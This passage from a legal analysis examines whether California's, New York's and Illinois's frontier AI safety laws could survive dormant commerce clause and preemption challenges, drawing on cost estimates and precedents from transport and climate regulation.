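The thresholds cover very few firms. While SB 53 was still a draft, *SB 53 FAQs* named only OpenAI and xAI as developers known to meet its conditions. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That projection will be too high if more developers get top performance from less computing power, as Anthropic has.

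California's law is hard to challenge as protectionist, because most of the companies it burdens are based there. New York's and Illinois's laws are easier to challenge, because they fall mainly on companies based in California. A challenger could argue that these states are regulating an industry whose headquarters, jobs and voters are elsewhere.

*Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* is precedent against most of that argument. No company produced or refined oil in Maryland, so the state's ban on refiners running gas stations affected only out-of-state companies. The Supreme Court still found no discrimination, because out-of-state companies that sold gasoline without refining it could keep running stations in Maryland on the same terms as local dealers. Similarly, a developer from Texas or California that falls below the thresholds can serve New Yorkers on the same terms as a startup in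 Brooklyn. If IBM, which is based in Armonk, New York, trained a model above the compute threshold, it would have the same obligations under New York's law as Google.

A size threshold can still disguise favoritism toward local companies. Massachusetts once let wineries that made no more than 30,000 gallons a year sell through wholesalers and also ship directly to consumers, while larger wineries had to choose one or the other. Every Massachusetts winery was under that limit. In *Family Winemakers of California v. Jenkins* (2010), the First Circuit struck the law down as discriminatory in both purpose and effect. To use this precedent, a challenger would need evidence that New York or Illinois set its thresholds to spare local competitors. The history suggests otherwise, because both states copied their thresholds from California, where legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening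 smaller companies behind the frontier," according to the text in AGORA.

New York's exemption for academic research at colleges in the state is harder to defend. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts Empire AI, a university computing consortium that the state helps to fund. A university in Massachusetts that trained a frontier model partly in New York would have to comply, while Columbia would not. No university is known to have trained a model that large, so the exemption may not have harmed anyone yet. If an out-of-state university sued and won, a court could strike out only the exemption, as the federal court in Boston did with the slaughterhouse exemption in the pork case. The large developers would then still have to comply with the rest of the act.

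Opponents of the laws put little weight on discrimination. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) call the principle against it "of limited significance" because few AI proposals explicitly discriminate against out-of-state companies. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* also finds no discrimination in the significant state AI laws it considers. The trade group NetChoice complains that Illinois's audit requirement will burden companies developing models in Illinois with costs that competitors elsewhere avoid. That would disadvantage in-state companies, whereas a protectionist law would favor them.

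### Who has to prove what under *Pike*

When a law discriminates against interstate commerce, the state must justify it. Under Pike balancing, the challenger must show that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. These benefits need only be "putative," so the state can rely on what its legislature reasonably expected without proving that the law works.

Challengers also face hurdles in the particular appeals courts that would hear these cases:

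- **California.** In *National Association of Optometrists & Opticians v. Harris* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that judges need not examine a law's benefits at all unless the challenger first shows a significant burden on interstate commerce. It added that such burdens usually come from discrimination or from inconsistent rules for activities that need a uniform system.
- **New York.** The Second Circuit requires a burden on interstate commerce that differs in kind or degree from the burden on local commerce. It applied that rule in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), when it let Vermont require labels on light bulbs containing mercury. The manufacturers had said they would have to label bulbs for the whole country.
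- **Illinois.** In *Park Pet Shop v. Chicago* (2017), the Seventh Circuit said that Pike balancing applies only if a law discriminates in practice. The same court's vaping decision makes Illinois the most promising place to argue extraterritoriality, but on Pike balancing it may be the least promising.

Six justices in *Ross* wanted to keep Pike balancing for laws like California's, so a challenger could argue that the Seventh Circuit's rule is now too strict. A trial judge in Chicago would still have to follow that rule until a higher court changed it.

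Compliance costs alone are seldom a burden in the constitutional sense. Judges look for something that obstructs trade between states, such as a rule that stops trucks at the border or forces companies to move work into the state. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina says judges look for "red flags," either especially severe disruption or benefits so speculative that the state's reasons may be a pretext. Another lawyer on the panel, William Jay, objected that making developers file disclosures before they deploy a model would mean they need a state's permission to do business nationally. But he conceded that filing might not be a huge obstacle if a court were only weighing the law's burdens against its benefits. The New York and Illinois filing rules are also milder than the ones he described, since they apply only to models with a link to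 the state.

When courts weigh a law's burden on commerce against its benefits, they have long given safety laws extra weight, and a state does not have to wait for a disaster before acting. When Maine banned imported baitfish, the Supreme Court held that the state could guard against risks that scientists did not yet fully understand, even if they later turned out to be negligible. Maine won under the strict test for discriminatory laws, so a neutral law should need less evidence.

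### The argument from a16z

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that Congress should govern the national market for AI models, while states should punish harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud. In their view, state laws on model development burden other states heavily and benefit local residents little. Startups would have to move money and staff from building products to paperwork. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. Safety could also suffer if a small developer neglected routine problems to assess catastrophic ones.

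Perault and Ramaswamy then try to distinguish *Ross*. Like Frazier and Thierer, they argue that a developer cannot treat one state as a separate market, as a pig farmer can. It also cannot always pass on the cost, because many people use AI for free and there is "no price to raise." As for benefits, they say the proposals require procedures without strengthening protection against harmful use, since a malicious developer could comply by building a large enough compliance department.

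New York has since changed its law in ways that weaken this argument. Perault and Ramaswamy were writing in September 2025, partly about a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They feared that New York could use the ban to block an open-source release everywhere. The amended act has no such ban, and its heavier duties apply only to large developers, which are not Little Tech in the ordinary sense. Companies that large also have paying customers. They may give away a basic chatbot, but they can raise the price of their subscriptions or business services.

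Their doubts about the benefits have some basis, since a framework does not stop an attack by itself and a developer can write a weak one. But the laws penalize a company that breaks its own published promises, and incident reports could warn officials of a danger that other developers share. California and New York, however, have no clear way to check that a developer follows its framework, as the law firm Akerman points out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the broader point that no existing mechanism can confirm AI companies' safety claims with confidence. The Illinois audit, the most expensive duty in the three laws, is therefore also the best answer to the charge that they produce only paperwork.

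In a later article, *The Evidence Gap*, a16z's lawyers Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complain that courts lack the evidence to weigh a state law's burdens against its benefits. They note that the Court in *Pike* called Arizona's interest minimal and offered no method for comparing it with the burden. They ask whether $3 of cost for every $1 of benefit is "clearly excessive" if $2 is not. They propose that every state AI bill include estimates of its burdens and benefits and an account of the alternatives, that governments review the results every six to twelve months, and that the federal office that reviews regulations publish analyses of suspect state laws.

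These proposals are sensible, and as the article acknowledges, better data might lead courts to uphold some laws and strike down others. But missing evidence currently helps the states, because the challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive. A judge who cannot tell whether it is should uphold the law.

### The reply from the Institute for Law and AI

*Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) calls a16z's theory "legally meritless," at least against the laws named in a leaked draft of President Trump's order. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, also predicted that the best-known frontier safety laws would survive. In his view, *Ross* mostly limits the dormant commerce clause to laws that deliberately favor local interests. An AI law that burdened outside developers and exempted local ones would probably fail, but the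 frontier laws do not do that. He also relies on the Court's distinction in *Pike* between Arizona's packing order and safety legislation.

Bullock mainly objects that a16z wants judges to overrule a policy choice. New York's legislators thought the RAISE Act would make people safer, and a16z disagrees. In *Ross*, Justice Gorsuch wrote that such choices usually belong to voters and their representatives.

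Bullock is probably right about the outcome, but "meritless" is too strong given how divided the justices were in *Ross*. The laws' popularity doesn't settle the question, since the Supreme Court has struck down safety laws that elected legislators supported. Bullock also wrote before Illinois enacted its audit requirement, so his prediction covers only the two laws that cost less to comply with.

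### What compliance might cost

No published estimate covers all three laws as enacted. The closest is in Will Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). Rinehart, a critic of the RAISE Act, asked several AI models to read an earlier version of the bill and estimate the work it would require. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

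The illustration below takes a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold, for which the relative cost is highest, and makes these assumptions:

- The first state requires the highest number of hours in Rinehart's range.
- Each hour costs $400. This is slightly more than the highest rate, $395 for a contract software engineer, in Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*.
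- A second and a third state each add a quarter of the first state's hours, because the company can reuse its tests and most of its documents.
- The Illinois audit costs $2 million a year. This figure is a guess, as no published price is known.

| Item | First full year | Each later year | First-year cost as a share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | $1,124,000 | $640,000 | 0.22% |
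| Second state | $281,000 | $160,000 | 0.06% |
| Third state, without an audit | $281,000 | $160,000 | 0.06% |
| Illinois audit | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 0.40% |
| Total | $3,686,000 | $2,960,000 | 0.74% |

Complying with the first state's law would cost only about $60,000 at the bottom of Rinehart's range of hours and at $56.40 an hour, the rate California's economists used for a mix of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers. The table probably overstates the hours, because the bill that the AI models read already included audits. But it leaves out state fees, product delays and the cost of the safety measures a company promises in its framework.

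The underlying estimates are poor. Rinehart calls his earlier figures of this kind "heroic." The Commerce Department's estimate for a proposed federal reporting rule on advanced AI works out to about 333 hours per company, which business groups called far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments firm guessed that the same rule would cost $570,000 to $815,500 a year. That guess is at least of the same order of magnitude as the table's cost for one state.

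Two conclusions hold even if the figures are wrong by a wide margin. A second or third state adds little cost when it asks for nearly the same documents, so the "patchwork" has added little so far. The audit accounts for more than half of the total, so a challenger would do better to attack the audit than the number of states. Even a $20 million audit would bring the first-year total to only about 4.3 percent of revenue for the smallest covered company, and a hundredth of that share for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The pork producers in *Ross* alleged a 9.2 percent rise in the cost of raising a pig. Costs and revenue are different measures, but a court seems unlikely to find a heavier burden here than in that case.

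### Putting a value on a small reduction in risk

An economist would value a safety law by multiplying the harm it might prevent by how much it lowers the chance of that harm. If a law costs *C* dollars a year, a catastrophe would cost *L*, and a share *s* of that loss would fall on the state, the law breaks even when it cuts the annual chance of the catastrophe by *C* / (*L* × *s*).

Suppose ten developers each pay $2 million a year for the Illinois audit, or $20 million in total. Assume that each life is worth $10 million, roughly the value federal agencies use, and that Illinois, with about 4 percent of the US population, would suffer 4 percent of the deaths.

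| Deaths in the catastrophe | Loss | Cut in annual risk needed, counting everyone | Cut needed, counting only Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 million | 4 percentage points | 100 percentage points |
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 0.02 points (1 in 5,000) | 0.5 points (1 in 200) |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 0.0002 points (1 in 500,000) | 0.005 points (1 in 20,000) |

The audit could not pay for itself by preventing only the smallest disasters the statute covers, but it easily could if there is a real chance of an engineered pandemic and the audit makes one even slightly less likely. Nobody knows whether a compliance audit would do that.

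The result also depends heavily on whether courts count lives saved in other states. *Pike* refers to local benefits, and in *Edgar*, the takeover case, the Court said that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere. A challenger would therefore count the costs to developers nationwide but only the lives saved in Illinois, 4 percent of the total. Applied strictly, this method would invalidate many state laws against dangers shared with other states, even where the benefit to the country far exceeded the cost. Illinois could reply that *Edgar* concerned private investments, whereas a state cannot protect its own residents from a pandemic without also protecting people in other states.

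A judge is unlikely to do this arithmetic, and will more probably ask whether the danger is plausible and whether the law is sensibly related to it. The attack on Hugging Face gives the states better evidence of the danger than they had when they passed these laws. Challengers would do better to dispute whether the required paperwork helps prevent harm.

### Trains, mudguards and trailers

The Supreme Court has struck down several neutral state safety laws because they disrupted interstate transport. These cases are the best precedents for the claim that AI needs one national rule.

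The Arizona law at issue in *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945) limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70. Longer trains were standard elsewhere, so railroads had to break them up before they crossed Arizona and put them back together afterward. This cost the two main railroads about $1 million a year. Arizona said that long trains injured workers when the slack between cars ran in or out. But shorter trains meant running more of them, which led to more collisions. Evidence from a months-long trial showed little or no net gain in safety, and the Supreme Court struck down the law.

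The state laws in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959) directly conflicted. Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks, while Arkansas required straight ones. A trucker driving between the two states had to stop and change them, which could take hours and involve welding near dangerous cargo. The trial court found that the curved guards had no safety advantage and created new hazards. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law, but wrote that it would have upheld it if the cost of adapting had been the only problem.

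The challengers' best reply to Bullock is *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), which shows that a state cannot shield a law from scrutiny by calling it a safety measure. Iowa banned most 65-foot double trailers, which neighboring states allowed. Trucking companies had to go around Iowa or use smaller trucks, which cost the industry about $12.6 million a year. The Court struck down the ban. A plurality relied on evidence that the longer trucks were as safe as those Iowa allowed, and noted exemptions that let some Iowans benefit from longer trucks.

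In all three cases, the state's rule physically interrupted traffic, and a court had evidence that the safety benefit was slight or nonexistent. The frontier laws cause no comparable interruption, since a chatbot gives a user in Ohio the same answer whether or not its developer has filed a form with New York. None of the three frontier laws requires what another forbids, as the Illinois and Arkansas laws did.

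Challengers can answer that the real danger is cumulative, because fifty states might each demand reports, fees and audits. The oil companies in *Exxon* made a similar argument, that the national market for gasoline left no room for state rules like Maryland's. The Court replied that the companies feared every state would adopt the same rule, not that states would adopt different ones, and it did not consider this a problem of national uniformity.

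### Can one program satisfy all three states?

Crowell & Moring advises developers to build "a single integrated program" for the three laws, and the texts of the laws support that advice. A framework detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California and Illinois, and one transparency report will satisfy all three states if its risk summaries are machine-readable.

Incident reporting takes slightly more coordination. A company that meets the shorter deadline in New York and Illinois will also meet California's, but it must send the report to one office in California, one in New York and two in Illinois. All three states ask for much the same information, including the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description.

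The Illinois audit adds work for developers but does not conflict with California or New York law, since neither state forbids audits and the auditor examines the framework that both already require. Under the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor can come from any state, and the developer may insist that it review sensitive material on the developer's premises. The law would be far easier to challenge if it required an auditor based in Illinois, as Arizona required its cantaloupes to be packed in the state.

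Challengers can point to a less burdensome alternative, which is relevant under *Pike*. All three laws let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of some or all state duties, but none accepts compliance with another state's law. A clause accepting a report filed in California would spare developers a small amount of duplicate work with almost no loss of safety.

The three laws could also diverge. New York's regulators can write detailed rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes, whereas California relies on recommendations to its legislature. Audit requirements may also spread. According to DLA Piper (2026), a draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license the organizations that audit large developers, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. If several states each required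 their own licensed auditor, a developer might have to pay for the same examination many times. A challenge under *Pike* would then be much stronger than any available today. Illinois has reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state, so its cities cannot add their own rules.

### What the developers say

Some of the companies that these laws could burden most support them. Anthropic praised SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta saw positives in it without endorsing it, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*; a16z objected. By then, legislators had made the bill easier to accept by dropping an audit requirement and raising the revenue threshold in response to opposition, according to a record from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

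OpenAI went further in Illinois and endorsed SB 315, including its audit requirement. According to Crowell & Moring, the company called the bill "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country" and said that the three states were starting to create "a de facto national framework." On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match all three laws. Much of the industry opposed the bill. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a fierce lobbying campaign against it, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. The report also says that New York had earlier removed an audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

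These endorsements do not bind other companies, and a law can be unconstitutional even if the largest firms support it. The most expensive duties fall on established companies, so Perault and Ramaswamy's warning that such companies may welcome rules that hurt smaller rivals does not fit these laws well. The endorsements would also make it harder for a challenger to persuade a judge that the audit places an excessive burden on interstate commerce, because two of the leading companies subject to it declined to oppose it and one asked for it.

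## Which state emissions rules survived, and which failed?

Climate change harms every state wherever the emissions come from, much as an engineered pandemic would spread from wherever it began. States have tried to limit the damage by regulating fuel and electricity produced elsewhere, and industry has challenged many of these rules in court. Rules challenged only under the commerce clause have mostly survived. Most of those that failed conflicted with federal pollution or energy law, and there is no comparable federal law for frontier AI.

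### How California scores fuel

California's low carbon fuel standard, in force since 2011, limits the average carbon intensity of the fuel that each company supplies to the state. Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gases a fuel releases per unit of energy. Companies below the limit earn credits, which they can sell to companies above it, according to a summary by Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation.

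The law firm King & Spalding says the dispute centers on how fuels are scored. The score covers a fuel's whole life cycle. For corn ethanol, California's Air Resources Board adds up the emissions from growing the corn, running the distillery, moving the ethanol and burning it, so two chemically identical gallons can get different scores. In the original default table, ethanol from one kind of gas-fired mill scored 98.4 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule if the mill was in the Midwest and 88.9 if it was in California, largely because Midwestern power plants burned more coal. A producer whose emissions were lower than its default score could apply for an individual score.

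Farm groups and refiners sued over California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, and a trial judge blocked it in December 2011, finding that it discriminated against other states and controlled conduct outside California. The Ninth Circuit reversed most of that ruling in *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2013). Judge Ronald Gould wrote for the majority that California scored ethanol by its emissions, and that a distillery's location mattered only when it affected those emissions. Some of the lowest scores had gone to ethanol from the Midwest and Brazil.

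Judge Mary Murguia disagreed about the ethanol rules. She thought the default table discriminated on its face because it sorted ethanol by region. Her objection has some force, because a clean Midwestern distillery had to apply to escape an unfavorable regional default.

Gould also rejected the extraterritoriality claim. He reasoned that a state may regulate sales within its borders to influence what companies do elsewhere. California's standard did not apply to ethanol sold and used in other states.

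The law firm Stoel Rives reported that the Ninth Circuit left it to the trial judge to decide whether the standard placed an excessive burden on interstate commerce. No court is known to have found that it did. AFPM, the refiners' trade association, asked the Supreme Court to review the rulings on discrimination and extraterritoriality, and the Court refused in 2014.

California replaced the standard in 2015 but kept the life-cycle scoring. In *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that its earlier decisions largely precluded the challenge to the new version. The court also reasoned that California could act on a global problem because it was trying to limit the harm climate change does in California, which is an ordinary use of the state's police power.

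These decisions bind the federal trial judges who would hear a challenge to SB 53. They allow California to consider how a company makes a product, even when the method leaves no trace in the product. They also allow the state to treat a global danger as a local concern, which partly answers the objection that an AI catastrophe threatens no state in particular. But the fuel standard applied only to fuel that companies supplied to California, and SB 53 has no such limit.

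An early injunction may not predict the final ruling, as a recent case from the same circuit shows. Oregon makes companies help pay for recycling their packaging. In February 2026, a federal judge suspended the law for members of a wholesalers' association. After a five-day trial, the court upheld the law in August against commerce clause and due process claims, according to the law blog Gravel2Gavel.

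### Colorado's mandate and Minnesota's ban

Colorado required utilities to get 20 percent of the electricity they sold to Colorado consumers from renewable sources. The Energy and Environment Legal Institute, whose members included a fossil fuel producer, pointed out that Coloradans get their power from a grid serving eleven states and parts of Canada and Mexico. It argued that Colorado was changing how companies generated power across the region.

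The Tenth Circuit upheld Colorado's mandate in *Energy and Environment Legal Institute v. Epel* (2015). Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, called extraterritoriality "the most dormant doctrine in dormant commerce clause jurisprudence," according to Justia's *Energy & Environment Legal v. Epel* (2015). He read the old price cases as narrowly as he would eight years later when he wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Ross*, and Colorado had neither controlled prices elsewhere nor tied its own prices to them. The institute appealed only its extraterritoriality claim, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Energy & Environment Legal Institute v. Epel*, so the court did not rule on discrimination or Pike balancing.

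Minnesota lost a case the following year over a differently worded law. Under its 2007 act, "no person" could import power from a large new plant that would add to the carbon dioxide emissions from Minnesota's electricity, which in practice meant a coal plant. The act also barred anyone from signing a new long-term contract for power that would increase those emissions. North Dakota, which mines and burns a lot of coal, sued along with several power companies.

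In *North Dakota v. Heydinger* (2016), Judge James Loken of the Eighth Circuit read the words "no person" in Minnesota's law literally. Electricity from a new coal plant mixes with other power on a shared grid, so a North Dakota utility selling that electricity to a North Dakota customer could not keep it from flowing into Minnesota. To be safe, the utility would need Minnesota's approval even for that sale. Minnesota replied that it meant to cover only power for its own residents, but Loken did not think the text allowed that reading.

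The rules' wording explains much of the difference in results. Colorado's rule applied to what utilities sold to Coloradans, so a coal plant in Wyoming had no duties under it. Minnesota's applied to anyone whose power crossed the border, including people who could not tell whether it had. The judges also disagreed about the law, since Loken read the price cases as covering any statute that controls commerce elsewhere. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the challengers in *Epel* had asked the Supreme Court to settle this question, but the Court declined.

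*Heydinger* is also weaker authority on extraterritoriality than its result suggests, because the other two judges agreed to block Minnesota's law but relied on preemption. Both thought the Federal Power Act, which puts wholesale electricity sales under a federal commission, preempted the law. One thought the Clean Air Act did too, because Minnesota was trying to reduce emissions from power plants in other states.

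### The Clean Air Act's rules for cars

Congress can decide how far states may regulate each source of emissions. The Clean Air Act sets minimum standards for most factories and power plants and lets states adopt stricter ones. It bars states from adopting stricter standards for new vehicles, with an exception for California and the states that copy its standards.

| Provision | Applies to | Effect on states |
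|---|---|---|
| Section 116 | Factories, power plants and other sources, unless the act provides otherwise | States may set stricter limits than the federal ones, but not weaker ones |
| Section 209(a) | New motor vehicles and their engines | States may not adopt or enforce their own emissions standards |
| Section 209(b) | California's standards for the same vehicles | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive the ban unless it finds one of three defects |
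| Section 177 | Other states with air quality plans under the act | They may adopt standards identical to California's if they give manufacturers two years' notice |

Congress created the ban and California's exception together in 1967. California had begun regulating exhaust before the federal government did, and Los Angeles had exceptionally bad smog. The statute offers a waiver to any state that had adopted vehicle emissions standards before March 30, 1966. Only California qualifies, though the statute does not name it.

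The EPA may refuse a waiver if California was arbitrary in finding that its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones. It may also refuse if California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions," or if they conflict with the act's requirements for vehicle standards, such as giving manufacturers enough time to comply.

Section 177, which Congress added in 1977, bars states that copy California's standards from requiring a "third vehicle" that differs from both the federal and California models. Carmakers therefore need to build at most two versions of a car, however many states copy California.

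The Supreme Court read the ban broadly in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004). The district, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, required operators of buses, garbage trucks, taxis and other fleets to choose cleaner vehicles when buying new ones. The district argued that it could regulate what customers bought because Section 209 only stopped it from regulating what manufacturers made.

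The Court rejected that distinction by eight votes to one. Justice Scalia wrote that an emissions standard is still a standard when the government enforces it against buyers. Otherwise, a state could regulate buyers to impose standards that Congress had forbidden it to impose on manufacturers. The Court relied on similar reasoning eight years later in *National Meat*, the slaughterhouse case. But the Ninth Circuit later allowed the district to apply its fleet rules to state and local governments, because a government may choose what it buys.

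### Congress withdraws three waivers

In June 2025, President Trump signed three resolutions that canceled California's most important recent waivers. These had allowed the state to phase out sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, require manufacturers to sell more electric trucks, and limit smog-forming emissions from heavy engines.

Congress used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it cancel a recent agency rule without the 60 votes that most bills need to advance in the Senate. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes it. The Senate voted to proceed even though its parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had both concluded that a waiver was not a rule covered by the law.

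California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. They argue that Congress used a procedure that does not apply to waivers. No final ruling is known as of early December 2026.

The EPA then tried to send Congress four more of California's waivers, covering cars, trucks and lawn and garden equipment. On September 2, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., blocked it from doing so (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The EPA had reclassified the waivers as rules, although it had long issued them as orders that decide a particular application (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*). Howell called the agency's defense "mind-numbing word calisthenics" and thought California was likely to win.

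Howell's order is a preliminary injunction and does not restore the three waivers that Congress canceled in 2025. California's earlier case over those waivers is harder, because the judge would have to disregard resolutions that both houses passed and the president signed, whereas Howell restrained an agency before Congress had voted. Courts seldom examine whether Congress followed its own procedures, and the Congressional Review Act restricts judicial review.

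### New York's bill for oil companies

New York's Climate Change Superfund Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2024, sought $75 billion from the largest fossil fuel companies to help the state adapt to climate change. It covered any company responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2024, if the company had enough contact with New York to satisfy due process. Each company would pay in proportion to its worldwide emissions, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

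Chief Judge Brenda Sannes of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York struck down New York's Climate Superfund Act in *West Virginia v. James* on August 31, 2026. Twenty-two states and several industry groups had brought the case (Drugmand, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*, 2026). It was the first ruling to invalidate a state climate superfund law, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act* (2026).

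Courts usually presume that Congress does not intend to displace a state's police power. Sannes denied New York that presumption because federal judges have applied federal law to interstate pollution for more than a century. At first they made the rules themselves, as federal common law. When Congress replaced those rules with the Clean Air Act, she reasoned, states could regulate interstate pollution only as far as the act allowed. The act's savings clauses let a state regulate pollution sources within its borders, but New York was charging companies for emissions everywhere.

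Sannes was following *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021), in which the Second Circuit had rejected the city's nuisance suit against five oil companies. The state tried to distinguish its act in three main ways:

- **It was a statute, and the city had relied on judge-made tort law.** Sannes saw no reason why this should matter. Both are state law.
- **It sought payment only for past emissions and did not limit future ones.** She answered that an obligation to pay damages is itself a way to regulate conduct, and that the challengers did not have to prove the act would actually change anyone's behavior.
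- **The federal government had itself stepped back.** In February 2026, the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and said it had no authority to limit them from vehicles. Sannes held that preemption depends on the authority Congress gave the EPA to decide, however the agency uses it.

Under the third answer, states may not fill a gap that the federal agency has chosen to leave open. This answer follows from *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that the Clean Air Act displaces federal common law even if the EPA declines to regulate.

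Sannes also held that charging foreign producers would intrude on foreign affairs, which the Constitution leaves to the federal government. She did not rule on the challengers' other constitutional arguments. Facial challenges rarely succeed, but this one did, partly because the state had conceded that the whole act would be invalid if she could not distinguish it from the city's lawsuit.

The federal government had also brought its own cases against New York and Vermont. The State of New York (2026) argued that its act neither occupied the same field as the Clean Air Act nor conflicted with any express foreign policy. On September 23, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled for the federal government and permanently barred New York from enforcing the act. Judge Scarsi had dismissed the government's suit over California's egg rules for lack of standing, but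 Castel's ruling suggests that states cannot count on that defense in other courts.

New York's act was still blocked on November 8, according to *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law* (Jones, 2026), and no appeals court is known to have ruled on it. Vermont passed the first such law in 2024 and faces two suits over it, *Chamber of Commerce v. Moore* and *United States v. Vermont*, both listed in *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes*. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether Vermont's law is valid. Vermont is also in the Second Circuit, so its trial judges must follow *City of New York*.

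### Boulder's case at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court may soon change the rule that decided the New York cases. In *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing Exxon Mobil and Suncor under state law for the costs of climate change. The Colorado Supreme Court let the suit proceed in 2025. The justices heard argument on October 5, 2026, and the Trump administration urged them to end the suit (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). No decision is known as of early December. More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the outcome (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*).

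The Colorado court and the Second Circuit disagree about what happens after Congress replaces federal common law with a statute. The Second Circuit held that the subject stays federal, so states can act only where the statute allows it. The Colorado court reasoned that federal common law no longer exists once it is replaced, so it cannot displace state law. It therefore asked only whether the Clean Air Act itself preempts Boulder's claims, and held that it does not. If the Supreme Court agrees with Colorado, New York would have a much better case on appeal. Law360's *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights* cites experts who think the Supreme Court's decision could make the first New York ruling matter little.

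### What carries over to frontier AI

California's vehicle waiver is a poor precedent for either side of the AI debate. Section 209 forbids states to regulate car exhaust without the EPA's permission, so California needs a waiver. No federal statute forbids states to regulate the safety practices of frontier developers, so California needed no waiver to enact SB 53, and Congress and federal agencies have none to revoke. Defenders of state AI laws, however, cannot cite the vehicle waiver as evidence that Congress wants California to lead on AI. New York and Illinois chose to copy much of SB 53, and no equivalent of Section 177 stops other states from writing quite different laws.

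Even without a federal statute to rely on, a challenger could cite the New York climate rulings to argue that frontier AI, like pollution between states, needs a single federal rule. That argument would be weak, because the pollution cases rest on a century of federal decisions and AI safety has no such history. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2026), the Supreme Court let a state-law injury suit against a military contractor proceed because neither the Constitution's text nor any federal statute justified blocking it. A company will struggle to show that the Constitution blocks state rules on published safety frameworks when it did not block a suit arising from a combat zone. A broad ruling for the oil companies in *Suncor* would make the challenger's argument easier.

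Challengers would still have a practical reason to prefer preemption to Pike balancing. In *West Virginia v. James*, the challengers won without gathering evidence about the act's effects because they raised only legal questions. Under Pike, a developer that challenges the Illinois audit as too burdensome would have to prove what the audit costs.

The foreign affairs argument against SB 53 is strongest when the law is applied to a foreign laboratory. A judge could object to California supervising a company in Beijing or Paris without doubting the state's power over one in San Francisco. The New York act was much more vulnerable to this argument because it based each company's bill on fuel production around the world.

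The wording that caused Minnesota's law to fail is a closer parallel to SB 53, which is as open-ended as Minnesota's "no person." California could not rely on a promise to enforce SB 53 only against companies with local ties if a judge thought the text ruled out that limit. New York's act has a scope clause, so it more closely resembles Colorado's mandate. *Heydinger* does not bind federal judges in California, New York or Illinois, but a challenger would certainly cite it.

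Even under the strictest pollution cases, the state where the pollution originates keeps considerable power. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), people in Vermont complained that a New York paper mill was fouling Lake Champlain. The Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act barred them from suing the mill under Vermont's nuisance law, but allowed them to sue under New York's. By analogy, California would have the best claim to regulate the risks of frontier AI, because most leading developers are based there. The analogy is less useful to New York and Illinois.

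## Does any existing federal statute already displace state frontier AI laws?

No federal statute in force in early December 2026 regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Congress has passed AI laws on other subjects. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with intimate images published without consent. Congress has not enacted any of the bills on frontier safety. To win on preemption, as the challengers to New York's climate law did, a company therefore has to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes or on the federal government's control of foreign affairs.

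### What a challenger has to show

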